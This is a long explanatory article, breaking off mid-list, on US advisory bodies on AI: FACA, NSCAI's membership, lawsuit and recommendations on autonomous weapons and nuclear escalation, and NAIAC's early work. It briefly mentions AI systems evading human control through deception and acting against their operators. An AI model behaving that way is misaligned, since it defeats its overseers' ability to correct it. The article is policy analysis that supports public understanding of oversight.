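# US executive-branch scientific advisory bodies on artificial intelligence

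## How scientific advice on AI reaches the US president

Since 2018 several official bodies of outside experts have advised US presidents and federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). Most are advisory committees, which include people from outside government and give nonbinding advice to a president or an agency. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary 15-member commission that finished its work in 2021. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) dates from a January 2021 statute, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, administers it. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) covers all of science, and each president re-creates it. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private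 institutions chartered by Congress that the government often pays to study a question.

| Date | President | Body | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, October 2020 | Trump | NSCAI | Interim reports |
| March 2021 | Biden | NSCAI | Final report |
| May 2023 | Biden | NAIAC | First-year report |
| April 2024 | Biden | PCAST | AI in scientific research |
| 2024–2025 | Biden, then Trump | National Academies | Jobs, cybersecurity and safety engineering |
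| March 2025 | Trump (ordered under Biden) | National Academies | AI and biological threats |
| 2026 | Trump | PCAST | AI risk (requested as of December 2026) |

An advisory body can study a question, take evidence, publish its conclusions and brief the officials who asked. It can also draft legal text for them. NSCAI's *Final Report*, for example, included draft bills and executive orders so that Congress and the president could act quickly. But an advisory body's advice is not binding, and only the president, a federal officer or Congress can turn it into policy.

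### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most of these bodies work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which Congress passed out of concern that advisory committees had multiplied and that outsiders were influencing officials out of public view. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service. Statutes required 58% of them and presidential directives only 3%.

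The law's current text, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2024), has four main rules:

- **Charter.** A committee may not meet until someone has filed a charter that sets out its purpose, its duties, the official it reports to, its likely cost and how often it expects to meet.
- **Balance.** Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of the committee's functions. There is no formula for this, and no quota for scientists or anyone else.
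- **Openness.** Meetings are open to the public, with advance notice, and anyone may file a statement. The committee keeps detailed minutes and lets the public inspect its papers. Officials can close a session, for instance to discuss classified material, if they give written reasons.
- **Expiry.** A committee ends after two years unless the president or agency renews it or a statute provides otherwise.

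The openness rule does not cover all of a committee's work, which can make it hard to trace how a report took shape. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that FACA does not generally apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, and that members may meet privately to do research or draft papers. Much of the work can therefore happen in private before the full committee discusses it in public. The government also has some control over meetings, because a federal official must attend each one and can adjourn it. For committees that do not advise the president, that official also approves the agenda.

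Courts enforce these rules. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (Scientific American, April 2026) describes two recent cases. In January 2026 a court ruled against the Energy Department over a climate panel it had assembled privately, outside FACA. In March a judge temporarily blocked new appointments to the government's main vaccine committee because they probably broke the balance requirement. Neither case concerned AI, but the same rules cover NAIAC and PCAST.

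The Federal Advisory Committee Act places only one duty on the recipient of advice. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for taking none within a year. The act sets no penalty for failing to do so. It is unclear whether this duty covers reports from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. That committee advises the president, which is enough to meet the act's definition of a presidential advisory committee, but Stuessy and Marchsteiner read the duty as applying only to committees that a president established.

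### Three legal footings

How easily a new administration can get rid of an advisory body depends largely on what created it.

A statute gives an advisory committee the strongest formal protection, because an executive order cannot terminate a committee that Congress has required. Congress created both the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. It intended NAIAC to last, while NSCAI was temporary. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section exempts NAIAC from the Federal Advisory Committee Act's expiry rule and requires it to report at least once every three years. An administration that cannot abolish NAIAC can still leave it without members or a charter. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the members, and Congress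 set neither a number of seats nor a deadline for filling them. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, treats a permanent statutory committee with no approved charter as "administratively inactive", and such a committee cannot do business.

PCAST exists by executive order, so a president can revoke it. Trump revoked Biden's PCAST order on 20 January 2025, in item (r) of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he revoked it again in the order that set up his own council, published as the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). That order allows up to 24 unpaid members and set the council to expire after two years. Trump later extended it to 30 September 2027 in the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). A president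 can also leave the council empty. In Trump's first term it was dormant for nearly three years, according to McKenzie's *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’* (2024).

In January 2025, Trump delegated his functions under the Federal Advisory Committee Act for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to the Secretary of Energy, but kept the duty of reporting to Congress. The September order transfers those functions without that exception and overrides earlier orders. On a plain reading, the Energy Secretary is now responsible for responding to public PCAST reports, including any on AI risk.

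The National Academies are outside the executive branch. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and under the U.S. Code's *National Academy of Sciences* chapter it must report on "any subject of science or art" when the government asks. It may recover its actual expenses but may not charge a fee. In practice, an agency signs a contract for a study, and can skip competitive bidding if it decides that no other source is suitable. A president cannot dissolve the Academies by order, but an administration can stop commissioning studies or ignore the ones it has paid for.

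FACA excludes committees that the Academy creates, and a separate provision (originally section 15, now section 1014) covers them. GAO's *Federal Research* (1998) recounts that Congress added it after the Academy sought relief from the general act. It works indirectly, by restricting what agencies may use. An agency may not rely on an Academy committee's advice if any federal official managed or controlled the committee. The Academy must also publish the names and short biographies of its appointees, take public comment on them, and avoid conflicts of interest or else disclose them. Sessions where the committee gathers evidence from outsiders are normally open. The committee may deliberate in private, which a FACA committee ordinarily may not, but the Academy must then publish a brief summary of the meeting.

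Agencies can also set up committees on their own authority, and these are the easiest to close. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), senior agency leaders can eliminate committees that no statute requires.

### Where academics come in

An academic member is one whose main post when appointed was at a university or non-profit research institute. This includes a professor who also advises a company, but not a company's chief scientist who holds a visiting title at a university. The rule is crude, but it can be applied consistently to every body, unlike looser descriptions such as "leading researchers".

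Academics are not guaranteed a particular share of the seats on NAIAC or PCAST. Under the NAIAC statute, members should represent several backgrounds, including academic institutions, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. Trump's PCAST order describes uniting minds from "academia, industry, and government" and lets him decide the mix. By contrast, in the section of the U.S. Code right after the NAIAC statute, Congress reserved 4 of the 12 seats on a task force about shared AI research computing for people from higher education.

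Academics also contribute to committees without being members, by working as staff, speaking at meetings by invitation and sending written comments. The National Academies have outside experts review each draft report and later publish the principal reviewers' names. They also open a 20-day comment period whenever they provisionally appoint someone to a committee under Section 15, according to their *Provide Comments on a Project*. Counting members therefore understates how many academics a committee heard from, but it is still the best simple measure of who had to agree to the final text.

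### Catastrophic risk and how far a report engages with it

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable lasting damage from AI. It can arise in three ways. The first is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to do enormous harm, such as making a biological weapon or disabling a country's power supply. The second is escalation of war, in which AI in weapons, surveillance or military planning pushes a crisis into a conflict that people would otherwise have prevented. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or correct. This definition excludes biased hiring software, fraud and lost jobs, which are also serious and which advisory bodies have written about at length.

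Reports differ widely in how far they go into the subject. There are four levels of engagement, each shown here with an invented sentence.

| Level | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | "Hospitals will need better data and trained staff to benefit from AI." |
| Names it | "Some experts fear that AI could help terrorists build biological weapons." |
| Analyses it | "Current models can explain how to grow a virus, but a novice would still fail at the bench, so the main danger is help for people with some training." |
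| Recommends action on it | "The Commerce Department should test each new frontier model for help with pathogen design before release." |

(A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time.)

A single report can sit at different levels for different routes to catastrophe. It might include a detailed plan against biological misuse but not mention loss of control. The word "safety" is weak evidence that a report covers catastrophic risk, since it may refer only to reliable medical software. The levels measure only attention, so a report at a high level can still make foolish recommendations. A committee may also leave out catastrophic risk because nobody asked about it, so the omission means little without knowing the committee's instructions.

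### Biden's order and Trump's plan

Two policy documents form the background to most of the advice given since 2023. Officials wrote both of them.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, printed as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Much of its safety section concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. These cover misuse and loss of control. The definition does not mention escalation of war, and the order left military AI to a separate memorandum. Developers had to tell the government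 about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Until officials set a better threshold, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden also told the Defense Department to commission the Academies' study of AI and biological threats, and he had the Department of Homeland Security create an AI safety board. The 2024 Republican platform promised to revoke the order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new plan.

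That plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, was published on 23 July 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose director usually leads or co-leads PCAST, led its development, drawing on more than 10,000 public comments. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a January 2026 hearing, the plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of the plan concerns faster development and wider use of AI, but it also addresses catastrophic risk. It gives a small center within NIST the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including weapons of mass destruction, and recommends research on AI control, or how to keep AI systems under human control. The main difference from Biden's approach is that the NIST center works through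 voluntary agreements with companies, whereas Biden required developers to report.

### Why adoption is hard to prove

When Congress enacts a measure months after a committee recommended it, the recommendation may have caused the law. But the bill may already have been in draft, the same few experts may have persuaded both groups, or the committee may have recommended what agency staff told it they were planning.

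The screening of DNA orders shows why a match between advice and policy doesn't prove that the advice had influence. Biden's order required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework, to make it harder to order the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Trump revoked that order, and six months later his Action Plan recommended mandatory screening for federally funded research institutions. An advisory report that favored screening at any point in those years would therefore look influential under both presidents, even if it had influenced neither. The same problem applies to the House Science Committee briefing, which says that many of the 89 recommendations in a December 2024 House task force report "align with" the Action Plan. Its examples are computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better evaluations,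 all of which had many other supporters.

Trump's order makes two White House officials, his science adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto, the co-chairs of PCAST. He also gave the holders of those posts a leading part in reviewing Biden's AI policies. Because the co-chairs both sign PCAST's advice and help make policy, a match between the advice and the policy shows almost nothing about how much PCAST's outside members influenced the policy.

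Copied text is the strongest evidence that advice influenced a policy. NSCAI's draft bills are useful because anyone can compare them with the law that Congress passed. A citation of the report in a statute, an order or an agency document is also much better evidence than resemblance, though officials sometimes cite a report to support a decision they have already made. So is a statement by an official who took part in the decision, particularly one made at the time. A body's account of its own success deserves more caution. NSCAI's claim that Congress had "already adopted a number of our recommendations" in the defense act for 2021, for example, needs checking against the text of that act. If the only evidence is similar content and a plausible date, one can say at most that the policy was consistent with the advice.

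## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

Congress created NSCAI in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The commission started work under Trump and approved its final report on 1 March 2021, six weeks into Biden's term.

Congress's main instruction to NSCAI was to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report lists the topics, which range from competitiveness and research funding to ethics and military risk. Two of them left room for catastrophic risk. The one on military risk included "escalation dynamics", and another covered AI's future evolution and "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology". Congress therefore told NSCAI to study escalation and at least allowed it to study loss of control.

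### The commissioners and their employers

The leaders of six congressional committees, one from each party, picked 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce picked the other three. The privacy group EPIC, short for Electronic Privacy Information Center, listed their posts as of December 2019:

| Main post | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Technology companies and investors (6) | Eric Schmidt, chair (former head of Google); Safra Catz (Oracle); Eric Horvitz (Microsoft); Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services); Andrew Moore (Google Cloud); Gilman Louie (venture capital) |
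| Universities and non-profit research institutes (5) | Steve Chien (Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory); Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition); José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University); William Mark (SRI International); Jason Matheny (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University) |
| Other (4) | Robert Work, vice chair (former Deputy Secretary of Defense); Katharina McFarland (consultant and former Pentagon official); Mignon Clyburn (Open Society fellow and former communications regulator); Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests for the intelligence agencies) |

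That makes five academic members out of 15. All five were managers, and none worked mainly as an ordinary professor. The count on the date of appointment could differ by one or two, because Moore was a dean at Carnegie Mellon University until the end of 2018 and Matheny's center opened only in 2019.

At least two commissioners already knew the literature on extreme risks, so if the commission said little about loss of control, unfamiliarity with the idea was not the reason. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2007, Matheny argued that reducing this risk could be worth the cost even if the chance of extinction was small. Horvitz, who later joined Biden's science council, organized a panel of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009 on the long-term future of their field.

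Critics more often objected on financial grounds that four commissioners worked for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google while advising the government to buy and fund more AI. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose the same four companies to share a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The award is weak evidence of favoritism, since few other suppliers could have done the work, but it shows how much the commissioners' employers stood to gain from the general direction of the advice.

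Schmidt drew the sharpest criticism. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made dozens of investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. It found no sign that he had broken ethics rules and noted that the commission was meant to include people from industry. Records that EPIC obtained revealed that he had also filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form.

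### The lawsuit over secret meetings

EPIC got those records by suing. In its first year, NSCAI held dozens of closed meetings and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC asked for the commission's records and for advance notice of its meetings, received neither, and filed suit on 27 September 2019.

The case concerned which openness law applied to NSCAI. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to release existing records on request, while FACA requires openness during a committee's work. The government first argued that NSCAI was not an agency, so FOIA did not apply. In December 2019, the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* and let the FOIA claims proceed. The government then argued that if NSCAI was an agency, it could not also be an advisory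 committee.

Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) rejected that argument too. In June 2020 he held that Congress had made NSCAI subject to both laws, and he ordered it to open its meetings and records. He dismissed other claims, brought under the law that governs agency decisions, because NSCAI had no power to decide anything. The two sides settled the rest of the dispute in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

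The commissioners described their openness in the preface, listing five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of live-streamed discussion, more than 2,500 pages released under FOIA and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. They did not mention the lawsuit or the full commission's five private meetings between March 2019 and January 2020.

The open phase allows anyone to compare the January 2021 text, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), with the version that the members approved in March. The two differ slightly on autonomous weapons. The commissioners changed the draft's statement that a global ban "is not in the interest" of US or international security to say that it "is not currently" in that interest. They also increased the number of recommendations for reducing the risk of war from four to five and cut a warning that AI weapons might disregard threats to civilians.

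### What the final report asked for

The report has 16 chapters and, with appendices, runs to nearly 800 pages. Schmidt and Work open their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* by complaining that Americans have not grappled with how much AI will change their economy and security. The report's main goal was for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). That meant having the groundwork for wide use of AI, including shared computing systems and staff who know how to use them. The intelligence agencies were also to automate many of their tasks by 2030.

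Schmidt told reporters that winning in AI would take "more money, more talent, stronger leadership", according to VentureBeat. NSCAI wanted civilian federal spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. To recruit talent, it proposed a corps of technologists who would work for the government part-time or for short stints, and a Digital Service Academy, a new tuition-free university whose students would owe the government five years' work.

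*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's Chapter 7, deals with safety in the engineering sense. It starts from the concern that if AI systems behave unpredictably, commanders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. Confidence is "justified" when there is evidence that a system will do what its users intend in the conditions where they will use it. NSCAI thought existing test methods could not supply that evidence, partly because AI systems tend to fail at the limits of what they were trained for, and those limits are hard to identify.

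Its proposals were fairly specific. The government should:

- pay for more research on robustness, security and interpretability (methods for seeing why a system does what it does);
- build systems that monitor their own components and limit the damage when one fails;
- test continuously, including after deployment;
- have NIST keep a current set of standards and measurement tools;
- appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security.

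Most of this would also help against loss of control, since a system that logs what it does and limits the damage from its own errors is easier to correct. But NSCAI's reasons concern unreliable tools. It describes false alarms, biased outputs, hostile tampering, and people trusting a machine too much or too little. A capable system that pursues the wrong goal is a different problem, because it may perform well on every test.

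### How a machine error could become a war

NSCAI addresses catastrophe most directly in Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The chapter first argues that if winning battles comes to depend on AI, competition will push states to field barely tested systems and to favor ones that react fast, which leaves people less time to supervise.

NSCAI expected Russia and China to handle this pressure worse than the United States. Neither country had published anything like Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials' approval for a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. The United States therefore could not assume that Russian and Chinese weapons would be safe, even if its own were.

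NSCAI describes three ways something could then go wrong. A system may fail to work as intended. Opposing sides' systems may interact in untested ways, which is hard to prevent because rivals do not test their weapons together. Or a machine or a person may misread a signal. None of these is new in war, but AI makes fighting faster and more automatic, which leaves less time to notice a mistake and back down.

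For example, two navies might be shadowing each other with armed drones when one side's drone classifies a sharp turn by the other's as an attack and fires. The other side's drones automatically return fire. Both navies lose ships before either admiral can make a phone call, and each has data showing that the other started it.

The chain is plausible, but NSCAI cites no experiment, wargame or past incident to support it and doesn't estimate how likely any step is. A skeptic could reply that militaries already use fast automated defenses, such as ship guns that shoot down missiles, and these haven't started a war. NSCAI would presumably answer that those systems work in narrow settings and rarely face each other.

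The nuclear version is the worst case. Russia reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization. If a government gave AI that authority, a false alarm could start a nuclear war with no person involved. Fear that a rival is planning an AI-enabled surprise strike could add to the danger by giving a state a reason to automate its own response.

### The remedies

NSCAI's first proposal was that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, include this in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia and China to make the same commitment. The commitment covers only the decision to launch. In a note, the commissioners say that AI should help with early warning and with checking whether a detected launch is real. A person could therefore still order a strike based on an AI error.

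The commission admits that nobody could verify such a promise. It argues that promises would help anyway, because a country that trusts others not to build risky launch systems has less reason to build one itself. This is closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, so promises can work. NSCAI mislabels it "a classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, which would make a promise that nobody can check useless. Whether the pledge would help depends on which game the nuclear powers are in. The commissioners note one reason for doubt, which is that some leaders might automate launch because they trust machines more than their own officers.

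The commission also wanted the State and Defense Departments to discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia in an existing dialogue, and to start an equivalent one with China. Those talks could lead to an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave near each other, modeled on the 1972 rules for US and Soviet ships at sea. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had published that idea in a January report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). The three countries might also agree on "automated escalation tripwires", built-in limits that stop a system from escalating in certain situations unless a person approves.

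The other proposals were more technical. The United States should agree with its allies on standards for testing and using AI weapons. The Defense and Energy Departments should look for ways to verify future arms control agreements, perhaps by having weapons keep tamper-proof records that foreign inspectors could spot-check. They should also design weapons that unauthorized people cannot use or reprogram, then consider sharing the methods with Russia and China, as the United States did with the Soviet Union for the locks that prevent unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons.

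Many of these ideas came from outside the commission. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes a November 2020 meeting at which arms control experts urged NSCAI's representatives to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, add tripwires and talk to Russia and China. Klare writes that all of these proposals appeared in the report in some form, though he otherwise found it steeped in Cold War thinking.

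### The case against a ban, and the replies

NSCAI opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons, for three reasons. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on what they are. Compliance would be impossible to check, because autonomy is in the software and no military will show foreign inspectors its code. Russia and China would probably sign the treaty and cheat, so a ban would mainly bind the countries that obey the law.

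The commission also argued on humanitarian grounds that better recognition software could reduce target misidentification, a leading cause of accidental attacks. It judged that well-tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war, provided a human commander authorized their use. It did not think a human had to approve each later step, but it wanted more frequent approval in changing environments such as cities than underwater or in space.

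An article in Just Security that month set out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the laws of war. Its central objection is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly whom it will kill, or where or when. The law requires a person to judge each attack in context, which is hard to do in advance when the details are unknown. Machine learning makes this judgment harder, because even the developers may be unable to explain what the system will treat as a target. The ICRC accepted NSCAI's reasons why AI weapons could escalate a conflict, but pointed out that the same unpredictability threatens civilians, a risk the commission had examined much less.

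The ICRC reply also makes definition less of a problem than NSCAI suggests. Both the ICRC and the United States generally understand autonomous weapons as ones that select and strike targets without human intervention, although that definition may be too loose for a treaty. The ICRC asked for limits on the types of weapon and where militaries use them, human supervision with an off switch, and possibly a ban on weapons that target people directly. It was open to rules short of a treaty.

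Verification is NSCAI's strongest argument, but the commission applies it unevenly, supporting an unverifiable promise on nuclear launch while rejecting an unverifiable treaty on autonomous weapons. One can defend the difference on the grounds that automating nuclear launch is terrifying and offers little military advantage, so states have little temptation to cheat, whereas autonomous drones are useful every day. NSCAI does not make this argument, though it leaves open the possibility of limits on particular technologies if states could one day verify compliance.

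### What groups working on extreme risk had asked for

In September 2020, three organizations concerned with catastrophic risk sent NSCAI 16 requests in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They were the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. They also cited a 2020 RAND Corporation wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, which is the kind of evidence that chapter 4 lacks. A single wargame shows that players can start a war unintentionally this way, but it is weak evidence of how often real governments would.

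| Request | NSCAI's position |
|---|---|
| Senior staff for AI on the National Security Council | Proposed a White House council on technology competition instead |
| Executive order on autonomous weapons, with a study of a possible ban | No such order in chapter 4; opposed a ban |
| More AI research on pandemics and climate change | Published special papers on COVID-19; mentioned climate in the draft |
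| Pentagon incentives that put safety before speed | Partial match: audits, and ways for staff to raise concerns |
| Emergency channels and rules for rapid de-escalation | Close match: talks, tripwires and the nuclear pledge |
| A defined use for each system before development | Partial match: possible labels stating the task a system was built and tested for |
| AI safety standards in Pentagon purchasing | Partial match: responsible-AI officials would shape purchasing rules |
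| Talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Close match |
| Support for non-governmental forums | Not in chapter 4 |
| Technical advice for countries that receive US aid | Not in chapter 4 |
| Review of AI directives at least twice a year | Chapter 4 refers to annual review of the weapons directive |
| An expert body on AI ethics | Match, but NSCAI had proposed it first |
| More attention to AI, especially general AI, in intelligence forecasts | The draft put breakthroughs in general AI "decades away" |
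| Funding for safety and ethics research | Close match on robustness and interpretability |
| Regular safety training | Match, but NSCAI had already called for it |
| Tests that cover rare, catastrophic failures | Partial match: stress tests, with no mention of rare catastrophes in the summary of chapter 7 |

The matches are weak evidence of the comment's influence, since arms control experts were asking for several of the same things. The unmatched requests are more informative. The three groups wanted Pentagon testers to look specifically for failures that are unlikely but could kill huge numbers of people. They also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a person, deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

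NSCAI did discuss general AI in the January draft. It wrote that success would have an enormous effect on security, that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and that the United States "should not shy away" from working toward it. The commissioners did not discuss whether anyone could control such a system. Many AI researchers at the time also thought general AI was decades away. The draft cites GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, as a breakthrough that few had predicted five years earlier.

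In chapter 4 the words "loss of control" refer to weapons falling into the wrong hands. These are the levels of engagement in chapters 4 and 7 and in the draft's discussion of general AI:

| Route to catastrophe | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of war | Recommends action | Causes set out step by step, with five recommendations |
| Misuse | Recommends action | Research on keeping autonomous weapons from terrorists and other unauthorized users |
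| Loss of control | Leaves it out | Treats failure as unreliability; welcomes general AI without discussing its control |

NSCAI also looked at misuse in biology. Its executive director wrote in a June 2020 paper that it took "no leap of imagination" to foresee an engineered pathogen worse than COVID-19, and the final report's opening chapter covers biological threats that AI could worsen.

### What became of the advice

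NSCAI closed in October 2021, so no later president had to decide whether to keep it. Its recommendations had mixed fortunes.

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the NDAA for 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto. It created NAIAC and a White House office to coordinate AI research. NSCAI had recommended some similar measures, but senators had introduced an earlier version of the Act in May 2019, two months before NSCAI's initial report, so the commission can at most have helped advance an existing idea. The same NDAA allowed the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on emerging technology, which matched NSCAI's recommendations more closely. However, Congress did not require the committee, and NSCAI still recommended a stronger version with three chairs in its final report two months later.

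The NDAA for 2023 provides better evidence. It includes the Advancing American AI Act, which names NSCAI's guide to responsible AI and requires the White House budget office to consider it when writing rules for how agencies use AI. Few advisory bodies are cited this way in a statute. Trump's budget office still relied on the act for its authority when it replaced Biden's rules in April 2025. But a requirement to consider a document is weak, and the two sets of rules differed a good deal.

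The nuclear pledge fared better than most of NSCAI's recommendations. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the document NSCAI had named for the pledge, committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this broader than NSCAI's proposal, because it covers the warnings and analysis that reach the president. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was narrower than the American pledge and had no means of verification, but it was close to the commitment NSCAI had wanted from China. The NDAA for 2025 then made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a nuclear order, and a law of this kind stays in force under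 a new president.

NSCAI's part in this is hard to isolate. The pledge restated existing policy, and arms control experts had pressed for it before the commission did. Some of the same people also moved into government. Horowitz, whose report NSCAI drew on, joined the Pentagon in 2022 and worked on its autonomous weapons policy. In 2023 the United States launched an international declaration on responsible military AI, which resembles NSCAI's call for shared standards. The declaration's first version included human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that dozens of countries endorsed that November omitted it.

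The talks fared worse. The United States suspended its nuclear dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Think tanks did most of the work on the proposed agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, and a private donor paid for some of it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the agreement. At the resulting workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

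Congress had not created the Digital Service Academy by the time Biden left office, nearly four years after the report. In August 2021 the government started the US Digital Corps, a small fellowship for early-career technologists, but it was a hiring program and could not train thousands of people. Civilian AI research was still getting only a few billion dollars a year in 2024, far below the level needed to reach the $32 billion target.

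### After NSCAI: two calls for a Manhattan Project

Schmidt continued the work privately through the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit he founded in October 2021 and led by NSCAI's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. As a private group, it has no duty to open its meetings or balance its membership. By January 2025 its view of general AI had changed completely from the 2021 draft. Its memo *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) called for "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Two months later Schmidt co-wrote a paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, that opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, arguing that rivals would see it as a threat and might sabotage it. The paper applies the kind of escalation argument described in chapter 4 to building the technology.

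The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had made the same call in November 2024. It is a legislative-branch body that advises Congress, unlike NSCAI's successors in the executive branch. The first of its 32 recommendations that year urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as quoted by MeriTalk. Critics replied that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to acquire AGI, and if they were right, an American crash program could help start such a race.

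## The National AI Advisory Committee, from 2022

Congress set up NAIAC as a lasting body, unlike the temporary NSCAI. The Commerce Department appointed NAIAC's first members in April 2022, six months after NSCAI shut down, and by January 2025 they had published more than 30 documents. Most concern everyday government business, such as buying AI, hiring people who understand it and supervising how police use it. A few discuss how much attention officials should give to extreme future risks when AI is already doing harm, a question NSCAI had passed over.

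### What Congress asked for

NAIAC advises the president and a White House office on the National AI Initiative, the government's program for coordinating its AI research, training and standards. The U.S. Code lists 13 topics for this advice. About half concern how the program is run, including its budget, management and strategic plan. Most of the others concern competitiveness, jobs, cooperation with allies, legal accountability and the spread of AI's benefits across the country.

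Congress's list of topics for NAIAC does not include catastrophic risk, but two topics come close: the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", and whether the Initiative deals adequately with "ethical, legal, safety, security, and other appropriate societal issues". NAIAC could therefore study misuse or loss of control, but had no duty to. Its near-silence on escalation means little, because Congress did not ask it about war. Its silence on AGI matters more, because Congress did ask about that, and none of the committee's papers has AGI in its title. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out in its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) that the committee's charter also includes the phrase about AGI.

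The statute required a first report by 1 January 2022, but the committee still had no members on that date, and the report came out about 16 months late.

### The members

The U.S. Department of Commerce chose 27 people from public nominations and gave them three-year terms.

| Main post when appointed | First members |
|---|---|
| Technology companies and a trade group (13) | James Manyika, vice chair (Google); Jack Clark (Anthropic); Ashley Llorens (Microsoft); Swami Sivasubramanian (Amazon Web Services); Keith Strier (NVIDIA); Christina Montgomery (IBM); Paula Goldman (Salesforce); Sayan Chakraborty (Workday); Reggie Townsend (SAS Institute); Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot); Navrina Singh (Credo AI); Liz O'Sullivan (Parity); Victoria Espinel (BSA, which represents software companies) |
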